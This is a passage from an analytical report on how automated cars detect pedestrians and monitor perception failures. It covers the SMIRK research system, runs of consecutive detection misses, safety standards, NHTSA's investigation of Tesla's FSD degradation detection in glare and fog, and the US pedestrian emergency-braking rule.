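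The network that checks for unfamiliar input compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then tries to reconstruct it. It is meant to reconstruct familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the reconstruction error is too large. The team first gave the network the whole camera image. It responded to nightfall and heavy fog but hardly to an unfamiliar object, which occupied too little of the image. The team then gave it only the part of the image inside the detector's box. This worked better, but the network cannot check any place where the detector has drawn no box.

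### The construction worker

The table shows the results of the final test on 208,884 images. The first row counts all images, including the few without a pedestrian.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, share of images within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Phantom detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | at most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
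| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but this is true only because the limit on repeated misses changed. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image runs, while the test report uses 3%. Under the 1% limit, the detector produces too many phantoms without the check, and it still fails with the check because too many runs contain repeated misses.

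According to the published counts, the check removed 307 of the 330 phantoms within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, nine for each phantom removed. All the rejected pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car. About 92% of the rejected detections were of the construction worker, whom the system missed 54 times without the check and 2,600 times with it, probably because his clothes were unlike anything in the training data.

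An earlier test with a man and a woman in ordinary clothes had not revealed this. In that test, the check removed 431 of 444 phantoms within 80 metres and rejected only about 20 correct detections. SMIRK also keeps treating an object as an anomaly once the check has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking for a person even if later images show them clearly.

The check guards against needless braking. It does not help when the detector overlooks a person, and it can turn a correct detection into a miss. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) relies on a redundant sensor to find missed objects. SMIRK already has one in its radar, which detects an object on a collision course before the camera detector starts. If the camera detector then finds no pedestrian, the disagreement could serve as a warning. SMIRK instead takes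 no action, on the assumption that other systems in the car handle objects that are not pedestrians.

### Braking in the simulator

The team also tested the complete system, including the brakes. They selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and direction, so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. The outcomes were the same when the team randomly varied the numerical settings by up to 10%.

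In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the brakes cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 m/s. The car and the pedestrian would have met after about one second. Full braking for even half that time should have cut the speed by several metres per second, so something other than the detector probably delayed the brakes. Borg and colleagues do not explain the result.

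The SMIRK team acknowledges the limits of its simulation. Apart from moving clouds, a scene contains only what a script puts there, so the detector has been exposed to very few of the things it could mistake for a person on a real road. All the human figures share one radar signature and all the shapes share a simpler one. More realistic signatures might have changed the results. The team has not analysed how the safety argument would apply to a real car and states that nobody should ever use SMIRK in one.

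### Nine misses in a row

Even in a real car, a miss rate would not measure how often the car hits somebody. A tracker can bridge a few missed frames, so a collision usually requires a run of misses. In the stopped-car example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the tracker loses the track after nine misses, and five more cause a crash. At ten frames a second and 40 km/h, values used elsewhere in the same study, these 14 frames last 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels about 16 metres.

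A detector's misses cluster, because whatever caused the first one, such as the pedestrian's clothes, the background or the light, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. This makes a long run of misses much more likely. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and each miss is independent, the chance of missing them in nine consecutive frames is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but the detector has a 90% chance of missing the pedestrian again after each miss, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or 4.3%.

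SMIRK's results show this clustering even in ideal weather. Without the check, the detector missed about 0.14% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses had been independent, about 0.002% of the five-image runs would have contained two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, roughly 70 times as high.

A safety case can go badly wrong when it moves from a detector's miss rate to a crash rate. The stopped-car example follows a template from *The missing link* (2021), which connects evidence about a detector to a claim about the whole car through "hazardous misperception patterns", such as a run of misses. The example assumes one stopped car every 500 metres, a detector that misses an object in 23% of frames and, to be deliberately cautious, a crash every time the detector misses a stopped car. That gives one crash every 2.2 kilometres. If a crash instead required 14 independent misses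 at the same rate, there would be one in nearly 400 million kilometres. Neither figure is believable, and the true crash rate, which lies between them, cannot be calculated from the miss rate alone.

Developers therefore need to measure how long misses last. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations in which a self-driving car followed another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much greater effect.

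The 2025 study of the stopped car also proposes a monitor that learns the weather, light and streets in which the detector is unreliable. The results do not support the abstract's claim that this monitor improves safety more than existing ones. On misses that could lead to a crash with a stopped car, its safety gain was zero, while a monitor that gave warnings at random caught about 40% of them. The random monitor also raised false alarms in 43% of frames, compared with 3% for the proposed one. The researchers attribute the low gain to having already excluded the worst conditions, which left little to catch. The published rates imply only about ten hazardous frames, too few to rank the monitors.

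### Checking a lost pedestrian against image motion

If misses come in runs, a monitor could look for the start of a run. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure, developed at Bosch, that does this with optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. The flow inside a pedestrian's bounding box normally changes smoothly. A sudden jump suggests that something has happened there, such as an object moving in front of the person.

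For the current frame and the five before it, the software takes the median horizontal flow inside the box and fits a straight line to these values. The total deviation from the line is ε, and Δd is the latest change in the box's diagonal. The credibility score is

c-flow = 1 / (1 + e^−(Δd/ε))

The software first normalises Δd and ε, but the published description does not specify how. The normalisation must allow the ratio to be negative, because otherwise the score could not fall below 0.5. A score near 1 supports a detection, and one near 0 suggests that the detector has missed the person.

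When the detector misses a person, the software estimates their bounding box. It extrapolates the position of the upper left corner from earlier boxes and keeps the last known size. Two detections in the preceding five frames are enough for this estimate.

Lyssenko and colleagues tested the score on 142 pedestrian tracks from real street recordings, looking mainly at pedestrians less than two seconds from a possible collision. With a limit of 0.1, the score flagged 88% of the misses and no more than 1% of the correct detections. With a limit of 0.3, it flagged at least 94% of the misses and at most 2% of the correct detections.

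These rates are far better than those of the monitors that judge a whole frame, but the task was easier. The main test used human-drawn boxes for the missed people, which a car would not have. Estimated boxes gave similar scores (correlation 0.83) and reproduced about 97% of the warnings. More importantly, like other comparisons between frames, the measure cannot reveal a person the detector has never found.

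### Which pedestrians the count should include

Not every run of misses endangers somebody. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) combines recorded motorway traffic with a detector's error rates and estimates that 19.9% of severe perception errors could lead to a vehicle failure. The rest occur when no dangerous traffic situation exists. The figure does not apply to pedestrians in a city, but a developer could make the same calculation for them.

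Feifel and colleagues sort missed pedestrians by how well the camera could see them. Three of their categories are for people hidden by objects, by other people or by both. The remaining people count as foreground if their box is at least 190 pixels high and as background otherwise. Only 14% of the 2,549 pedestrians in the test set were in the foreground.

They also divide phantoms into boxes that are centred on a person but the wrong size, boxes that overlap a person poorly, and "ghosts", which are unrelated to any person and disrupt driving the most. In SMIRK's tests, most of the phantoms that remained after the check were poorly fitting boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been right.

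The categories make a test more relevant to braking, but they leave out some people in danger. The height of 190 pixels corresponds to a 1.7-metre adult 22 metres away. A 1.2-metre child reaches that height only at about 15.5 metres, so a child standing between those distances counts as background. A child mostly hidden by a parked car is not in the foreground either, however close the car is. The girl in Santa Monica would have been hidden like this just before she ran out. A developer could avoid the problem with shorter people by using measured distance instead of height in the image. Partly hidden people near the vehicle's path require a separate limit.

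### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

Two safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to a pedestrian emergency brake. The older one, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers hazards that arise even though everything works as designed, for example when a detector misses a pedestrian in fog. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards.

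Borg and colleagues outline the process from a draft. A developer identifies hazardous behaviour, looks for the conditions that trigger it and changes the system if the risk is too high. The developer then has to show through tests that the car copes with the known hazardous scenarios, and runs further tests to find unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet them. Each new scenario joins the known ones, and the process starts again.

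SMIRK's error log is an example of a record of known limits. It lists weaker results for pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image. The detector missed 16% of them in the final test, which matters because people who step into the road enter the image from the side. The log also lists children at long range, and it records that the check for unfamiliar input is unreliable close to the car. The team switched the check off for objects less than ten metres away.

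Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Collision Risk Estimation via Monocular Depth-Aware Object Detectors and Fuzzy Inference*, interpret ISO 21448 as also requiring monitoring while the car is driving. In the process that Borg and colleagues describe, a developer can add a monitor, among other changes, when the risk is too high. A monitor adds its own errors to the system, so the tests have to cover those too.

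ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends the two standards to AI components. It is less binding than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for these components, justify their choice of data, build an assurance argument and plan measures for after release, including monitoring. SMIRK predates the specification, but the AMLAS documents cover many of the same topics.

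Borg and colleagues point out that such standards leave each developer to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A company could follow the process carefully and still choose a lenient miss rate, or change a limit from 1% to 3% between the requirement and the test. Readers can see SMIRK's change only because the team published everything.

### Slow down, switch, stop or call someone

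The system also needs a planned response for when its monitor flags an unfamiliar object. SMIRK does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver, so a driverless car would need a different response.

The mildest option is to slow down. Liao and colleagues estimate depth from the camera image, pick out nearby objects from the depth map and compare them with the detector's boxes. An object without a matching box raises an estimate of collision risk, and the car begins to slow when the estimate passes 0.5. On street recordings, the depth map revealed 30% of the objects the detector had missed in ordinary scenes and 47% when the researchers added noise to the images. In a simulated car park, the system avoided more than 80% of collisions, including one with a cow, which the detector had not been trained to recognise. The researchers do not report how often the car slowed unnecessarily, which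 would determine whether passengers could tolerate the system.

*Connected Dependability Cage* describes progressively stronger responses for a driverless car. Several neural networks analyse the surroundings, and a voting system excludes one that disagrees with the majority about an object near the car's path. If a second monitor detects that the scene is unfamiliar, the car switches to a simpler method without AI. This method clusters LiDAR points and compares the clusters with fixed shapes, such as a rectangle for a car or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car can then continue under restrictions or make a controlled stop.

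The researchers tested parts of this design in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. In the first test, they attached a poster of a car to a box and placed it on the road. The camera network detected a truck, the LiDAR network detected no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was reasonable because the box was in the way. But two networks cannot form a majority when they disagree, so the monitor could detect that one of them was wrong but could not identify which one. A car that always stopped in this situation would also stop for every phantom near its path that only one network reported.

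In the second test, a man lay in the road in front of the car. The monitor for unfamiliar scenes had no examples of this posture, so it raised a warning and triggered an emergency stop. SMIRK would probably not have braked. Its requirements do not cover people lying down, and even if its detector had found the man, its check for unfamiliar input could have rejected him and prevented the braking. Both systems look for input unlike the training data, but the planned response determines whether this protects the pedestrian or the people in the car.

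After the researchers retrained the detector with images from the first encounter, it recognised the man and the monitor no longer triggered a stop. They present this as an improvement, but it is one only if the car's ordinary software then brakes for him, and they do not report whether it did. Recognising the same scene again is also weak evidence that the detector would recognise other people in other postures.

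Both tests were demonstrations without error rates, and the researchers did not test the switch to the simpler method. That switch may be hardest in the kind of scene they chose, because a man lying on the ground does not fit an upright cylinder. The simpler method would have to treat him as an obstacle without recognising him as a person.

If the car cannot resolve a problem, it alerts an operator in a remote control centre. The operator can look at the camera and LiDAR data, change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer the car remotely or send somebody to it. Remote help takes too long when a collision is imminent, so the car has to brake on its own. Cruise's staff in San Francisco connected within five seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in five seconds.

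## Tesla's degradation detection system and the US investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can steer, accelerate and brake for most of a journey, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it fails. It detects vehicles and pedestrians with cameras alone. Tesla added a monitor that detects when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and warns the driver. NHTSA calls this monitor the degradation detection system. Unlike the research monitors, it already runs in customers' cars. NHTSA has been investigating crashes in poor visibility since 2024. Its files are the best public record of how such a monitor performs in everyday traffic, although most of Tesla's answers are confidential.

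### A death in Arizona and the update that followed

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It developed the degradation detection system during this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the investigation. Without radar, the system has to assess the cameras largely from their own images.

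An Associated Press story published by KQED gives the police account of a fatal crash on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Two vehicles had collided that afternoon and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the helpers, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. According to Carscoops, the Tesla's driver wrote in his witness statement that he had no room to avoid the stopped cars by the time he saw them. Police said the sun had been in his eyes and did not charge him. They also named glare as a factor in the first collision, according to *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*.

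NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, while the police put it just after 5 p.m. on 27 November. That was just after midnight on 28 November in Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of Arizona, so the two dates probably refer to the same moment.

The police report does not mention FSD, according to Carscoops. NHTSA learned that FSD was in use from a crash report that Tesla submitted on 27 June 2024, seven months after the death. A standing order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated systems, usually within one or five days of learning about them. NHTSA later opened a separate audit because Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, according to the agency's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

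On 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. In its closing summary of the first inquiry, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA refers to updates "made in response to known subject crashes", which suggests a connection that the dates alone don't prove.

That inquiry, PE24031, began on 17 October 2024 and covered about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA opened it after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust, according to the opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail.

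NHTSA also changed its description of the suspected defect. In 2024, it was investigating whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. Since March 2026, the suspected defect has been that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. No camera can see through thick dust, but a carmaker can reasonably sell a car with that limitation if the car reliably detects when it has reached the limit. The agency now doubts that Tesla's cars reliably detect this.

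### Nine crashes with late warnings or none

By March 2026, NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the suspected defect. The woman in Arizona died, and the agency lists one other person as injured. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". NHTSA does not say in its summaries which crashes involved a late warning and which had none, though the difference would have been slight for a driver at motorway speed.

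Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system again either failed to detect the degraded view or alerted the driver too late. NHTSA found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead, or had never detected it, in each of these crashes. Reuters reported the same of many of the crashes reviewed, not just the further ones. On either account, the evidence of lost detections mostly concerns vehicles, and NHTSA does not say in its summaries whether FSD detected the woman in Arizona before the Model Y hit her.

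The finding is still relevant to pedestrians. Seen from behind, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers about three times the area of an adult, so glare or dust that hides the car will often hide a person at the same distance. However, a system that detects every vehicle through haze could still miss a person standing between them.

A monitor that compares successive frames could detect that FSD had lost track of a vehicle. If FSD never detected the vehicle, the warning would have to come from an assessment of the image or from another sensor.

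Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. "Affected" could mean only that an earlier alert would have made an impact less severe, or even that it would have made no important difference. Even if the update had prevented all three crashes, Tesla's own analysis implies that the other six would still have happened. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

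The nine crashes are not a basis for estimating how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA selected them for ending in a collision. This leaves out every drive on which the monitor warned in good time or the driver coped without a warning. Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency was examining six more recent incidents when it upgraded the case. It had also sent Tesla a data request in December 2025 about 22 reported incidents and another in March 2026 about eight, according to the subject lines of two Tesla letters, both titled *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025, 2026).

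### What NHTSA asked Tesla to demonstrate

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It wrote them to gather evidence, but together they could almost serve as a specification for any monitor that warns a driver about unreliable cameras.

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition because the car has wipers and headlights. Tesla has to sort the remaining conditions into those that weaken FSD's ability to detect and plan a path, those FSD recognises but drives through, those that make it hand over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise.

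The last group is the hardest to fill in accurately, because the monitor gave no warnings that a company could search for in its records. The company needs recordings in which people or a different sensor have established that the view was poor. The crash count has the same problem, because a company that has not labelled glare and dust consistently cannot reliably find the drives on which its monitor gave no warning.

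NHTSA also asks for four time intervals: from the first appearance of an obscured view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. A hypothetical case shows why the agency wants these figures. A Tesla is travelling at 110 km/h towards a stopped car when the sun begins to blind its cameras. The driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the middle of Exponent's range for an unexpected hazard at night, and then brakes at 7 m/s².

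| Step | Assumed time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| View becomes obscured until the monitor recognises it | 1.0 s | 31 m |
| Recognition until the alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert until the driver brakes | 2.5 s | 76 m |
| Braking until the car stops | 4.4 s | 67 m |
| Total | 8.4 s | 189 m |

For the driver to stop in time, the glare would have to begin at least 189 metres before the stopped car. If the alert came two seconds before impact, the driver would hit the car before touching the brake. The car travels only 46 of the 189 metres before the monitor issues its warning. Even with an instant warning, the driver would need the other 143 metres to stop, so a warning would come too late if the view deteriorated 100 metres from the car.

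If FSD disengages too soon after the alert, nobody is driving the car until the driver takes control, but if it stays on too long, the car is still being driven by software that has just detected a serious loss of visibility. NHTSA therefore also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement.

The agency wants to know the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and in clear conditions. A car could use these figures to set its speed. Suppose glare prevented FSD from detecting a stopped car more than 40 metres away. If the brakes responded within half a second, FSD could stop in that distance from about 73 km/h, so it should drive no faster until the view improved. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to respond could stop in that distance only from 43 km/h.

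### Errors in both directions

In the letter, NHTSA asks about components called the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. It wants to know how much training, validation and test data Tesla used for each, how many examples contained fog, glare or dust, and where Tesla set the threshold. These questions imply that both are trained classifiers. The agency also asks for ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers them.

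It asks for four counts: correct warnings, false alarms, missed failures and cases where the monitor correctly gave no warning. These counts would give the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated from the crash record. Both rates would still depend on how Tesla chose the test drives. If the drives took place only in dense fog or at clear noon, the monitor would score very well, but the results would reveal little about how it performs with a low sun behind a hill.

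False alarms matter in a fleet of this size. If 3.2 million cars each used FSD for half an hour a day and the monitor raised one false alarm per 100 hours of use, drivers would receive 16,000 false alarms a day. Each driver would get one about every 200 days, which most people could tolerate. If the monitor raised one per hour instead, drivers would soon learn to ignore the alert. NHTSA asks about every change since April 2023 that reduced needless warnings, braking or slowing in poor visibility, and asks whether each change caused the system to miss more real cases.

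In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA wants Tesla's reasons and any studies of how the change affected drivers. A less conspicuous alert would make sense if most of the earlier alerts had been unnecessary, but without a chime, drivers must look at the screen to notice it. A driver who is squinting into the sun, or looking away because the car seems to be driving well, could easily miss it.

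The agency is also examining what drivers expect of the system before any warning appears. Its letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's remark that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a company post about driving in whiteouts. Tesla must say whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Tesla does say on its website, in smaller print at the bottom of the page, that FSD needs active supervision. A driver who believed the bolder claims would have less reason to watch the road closely in fog and would probably take longer to react.

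### Handing over to a driver who faces the same sun

Warning the driver helps most when the driver can see better than the cameras. A person can look around a dirty patch on a windscreen, lower a visor or recognise a queue of traffic from a few brake lights. But the driver in Arizona had the sun in his eyes, so an alert to take over would have handed control to someone who was also dazzled. It might still have prompted him to slow down, which was the most useful thing he or the car could have done.

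The car could begin slowing as it gave the alert, without waiting for the driver. In the invented case above, slowing at 3 m/s² during the 2.5 seconds of reaction time would reduce the speed from 110 to 83 km/h before the driver braked. The total distance would fall from 189 to 151 metres. If the driver did nothing, the car would slow to 56 km/h within five seconds.

Slowing down can be dangerous on a motorway at sunset, because the drivers behind are facing the same sun and may not notice. Braking hard at every flash of glare would be dangerous. When the poor view persists, a moderate slowdown with the hazard lights on seems better than an alert alone, but someone would have to test how often it led to rear-end collisions. In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA concentrated on whether drivers got enough information to decide in real time. Its 2026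 questions about deceleration and braking are a welcome addition because they cover what the car does while the driver is still working out what is wrong.

### A spoiled picture and a miss in a clear one

The degradation detection system addresses only part of the problem of missed pedestrians, because there is no degradation to detect when the software misses somebody in a sharp, well-lit picture, as SMIRK did with the construction worker.

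An image can also be degraded without affecting detection. Glare may wash out the sky and one side of the road while every person in the car's path remains easy to detect, and an alert would then be a false alarm. NHTSA's definition sensibly counts light or dust as reduced visibility only when it interferes with FSD's analysis. But this makes the monitor harder to build, because measuring brightness or haze is much easier than predicting whether they will impair a particular network's analysis.

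A separate NHTSA investigation shows that FSD's errors are not confined to bad visibility. It began in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes, and covers 2.88 million Teslas, according to the Reuters story. The reported behaviour includes running red lights and entering the wrong lane, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). Some of these errors may have involved poor visibility, but a car can also misjudge a lane or traffic light that its cameras show clearly, and fixing the degradation detection system would not prevent such errors.

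### What counting photons could change

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that stopped glare from degrading its cameras' images.

A camera sensor measures how much light reaches each pixel. An image processor normally turns these measurements into a picture, and may compress or cut off the brightest values in the process. Tesla appears to mean that its networks receive the measurements more directly, before this loss. Suppose a sensor can record values up to 4,095 and the processor turns everything above 3,000 white. A pedestrian at 3,300 and the glaring sky behind them at 3,600 would both be white in the picture, but their measurements would still differ.

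Direct access to the sensor's measurements stops helping once the sensor reaches its maximum. If the pedestrian and the sky both measure 4,095, there is no difference for a network to find. Sunlight scattered by a dirty windscreen or inside the lens also adds light that software can't simply subtract. In thick fog or dust, much of the light from the person never reaches the camera. Direct access could therefore considerably reduce some effects of glare, but the principle doesn't support the claim that it "eliminates" glare, and it offers little against fog and dust, the other two conditions in NHTSA's case.

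The agency asks which cars and software versions have the capability and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It also requests all test results in reduced visibility and asks whether Tesla changed the thresholds of its two failsafes because of the capability. The question about thresholds matters because, if Tesla assumed that glare was no longer a problem and made the monitor less sensitive to it, any glare that still obscured the cameras' view would be less likely to produce a warning.

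### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Musk gave for dropping radar. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more confusion than information. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution. 试驾备忘录's (2026) *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site, also attributes to him the argument that conflicting data from several sensors is riskier than relying on a single sensor.

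The concern about conflicts is legitimate, since a car that braked for every radar echo would brake for harmless objects. Older automotive radars distinguish height poorly, so a stopped car can look like a bridge or a sign above the road. For that reason, driver assistance systems have often ignored stationary echoes at high speed. The vehicles on Interstate 17 were stationary, so it is far from certain that the radar Tesla removed would have made the Model Y brake for them, let alone for a woman on foot, who reflects much less of the radar signal.

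The comparison with human eyes is weaker. On Interstate 17, glare contributed to a collision before the Tesla arrived, and then kept the Tesla's driver from seeing the stopped cars in time. People can drive by sight, but they also crash in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating. A system sold as safer than a human driver needs to do better than people in those conditions.

Jalopnik presents the critics' case that carmakers have no good reason to omit radar and LiDAR, because both keep working in conditions that blind a camera. This is largely right for radar, whose waves pass through fog and dust and are unaffected by the sun. It overstates LiDAR's reliability, because fog and dust also scatter laser pulses. Extra sensors also don't guarantee a correct response, as the Tempe collision showed.

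According to earlier reports summarised in 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He later acknowledged in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, but thought no available radar was good enough. High-resolution radar has since become common, so that objection is weaker than it was in 2021.

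NHTSA is pursuing the same question through an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company submitted during the first inquiry. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on vision alone, and has requested the related emails, tests and safety assessments. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) directly links the request to Tesla's decision to remove radar. The document is not public, and its suggestive title doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers had measured or recommended.

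The critics have the better argument on the narrower question of whether radar is useful for checking the cameras. Radar doesn't have to be fully reliable for a monitor to use it, because a conflict with the cameras is reason enough for the car to slow down. Tesla lost this independent check when it dropped radar and began to depend entirely on cameras. Software that examines only camera images can recognise many kinds of glare and haze, but it has no separate measurement of the road to reveal the ones it misses.

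### Confidential answers and an open case

Tesla settled the lawsuit over the Arizona death in June 2026. According to IT之家, the family's lawyer confirmed the agreement and neither side disclosed the terms. IT之家 describes the death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to FSD. Tesla says it has changed the cameras on older vehicles and is working with regulators, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. It also says it has improved the software. Because of the settlement, the family's claims will not go to trial, where engineers would have had to explain the monitor's behaviour in public.

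Most of what Tesla has told NHTSA is also confidential. In December 2024, the company asked the agency to keep marked parts of its first reply confidential permanently. It argued in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that competitors could copy its technology and methods of investigation, and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear the brand. NHTSA published nothing from a later reply because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it, according to *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In 2026, a federal judge ruled in a separate dispute involving the *Washington Post* that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions could stay secret, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

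Tesla has a fair case for keeping its algorithms and training data confidential, but a much weaker one for withholding a list of the conditions that the monitor cannot recognise. Drivers need that list most of all, because they are the only safeguard when the monitor gives no warning.

The 24 answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the questions about which conditions the system recognises, how long each step takes, why Tesla removed the chime and how many errors the two failsafes make. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to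 have published any of the answers, closed the investigation or sought a recall.

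## Pedestrian emergency braking: the US rule and the tests

NHTSA, the agency investigating Tesla, also writes the safety standards for new vehicles. Its Standard No. 127, issued in May 2024, requires cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians and to notify the driver when a fault or a blocked sensor prevents this. The deadline is September 2029, but NHTSA has proposed moving it to 2031.

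Most new cars already have automatic emergency braking. Twenty carmakers promised it in 2016 and had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters story. But the promise covered only low-speed collisions with other vehicles.

### A dummy the car must not touch

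NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency's reply to the carmakers' objections, summarises the requirements. The brake has to work for pedestrians at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests, the car must not touch a dummy in any of these situations:

| Dummy | Highest test speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the right | 60 km/h | daylight and darkness |
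| Adult running across from the left | 60 km/h | daylight |
| Child running out from behind two parked cars | 50 km/h | daylight |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 55 km/h | daylight and darkness |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 65 km/h | daylight and darkness |

In the tests done in the dark, almost all the light comes from the car's own headlights. None of these tests includes a child. The agency does not test in rain, fog or smoke, or with the car heading towards a low sun. Two more tests check for needless braking, one with a steel plate on the road and one with a gap between two parked cars.

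A car fails if it touches the dummy even once. Carmakers asked for a more lenient rule, such as avoiding the dummy in five runs out of seven. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five, on average, would pass such a test 85% of the time, but would complete seven runs without contact only 21% of the time. NHTSA refused, arguing that other brake tests allow repeats because human test drivers vary, whereas here the car brakes by itself.

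The carmakers did win a change to the test with the child. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, calculated how long a car 1.57 metres wide would have to react. Its result can be reproduced from the test layout. The child dummy, moving at 5 km/h, takes 1.29 seconds to cover the roughly 1.8 metres from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of the approaching car's path. A car braking from 50 km/h at 0.9 g needs 10.9 metres to stop, so it must brake at least 0.79 seconds before it would otherwise reach the dummy. Because braking force builds up gradually, the car must start braking another 0.15 seconds earlier. That leaves 0.35 seconds to detect the child and start braking.

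The permitted tolerances could put the parked cars 25 centimetres closer, which by the Alliance's calculation left only 0.15 seconds. NHTSA agreed that this was stricter than it had intended and moved the parked cars outwards. In the new layout, the narrow car has at least half a second by the same method.

Real children can move much faster than the dummy. A child running at 3 m/s would cover even the longer distance in the new layout in about 0.7 seconds, but the car needs more than 0.9 seconds for braking alone. A car could therefore pass this test and still, when driving at the same speed and with the same clearance, hit a child who ran out in front of it.

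### Contact, cost and needless braking

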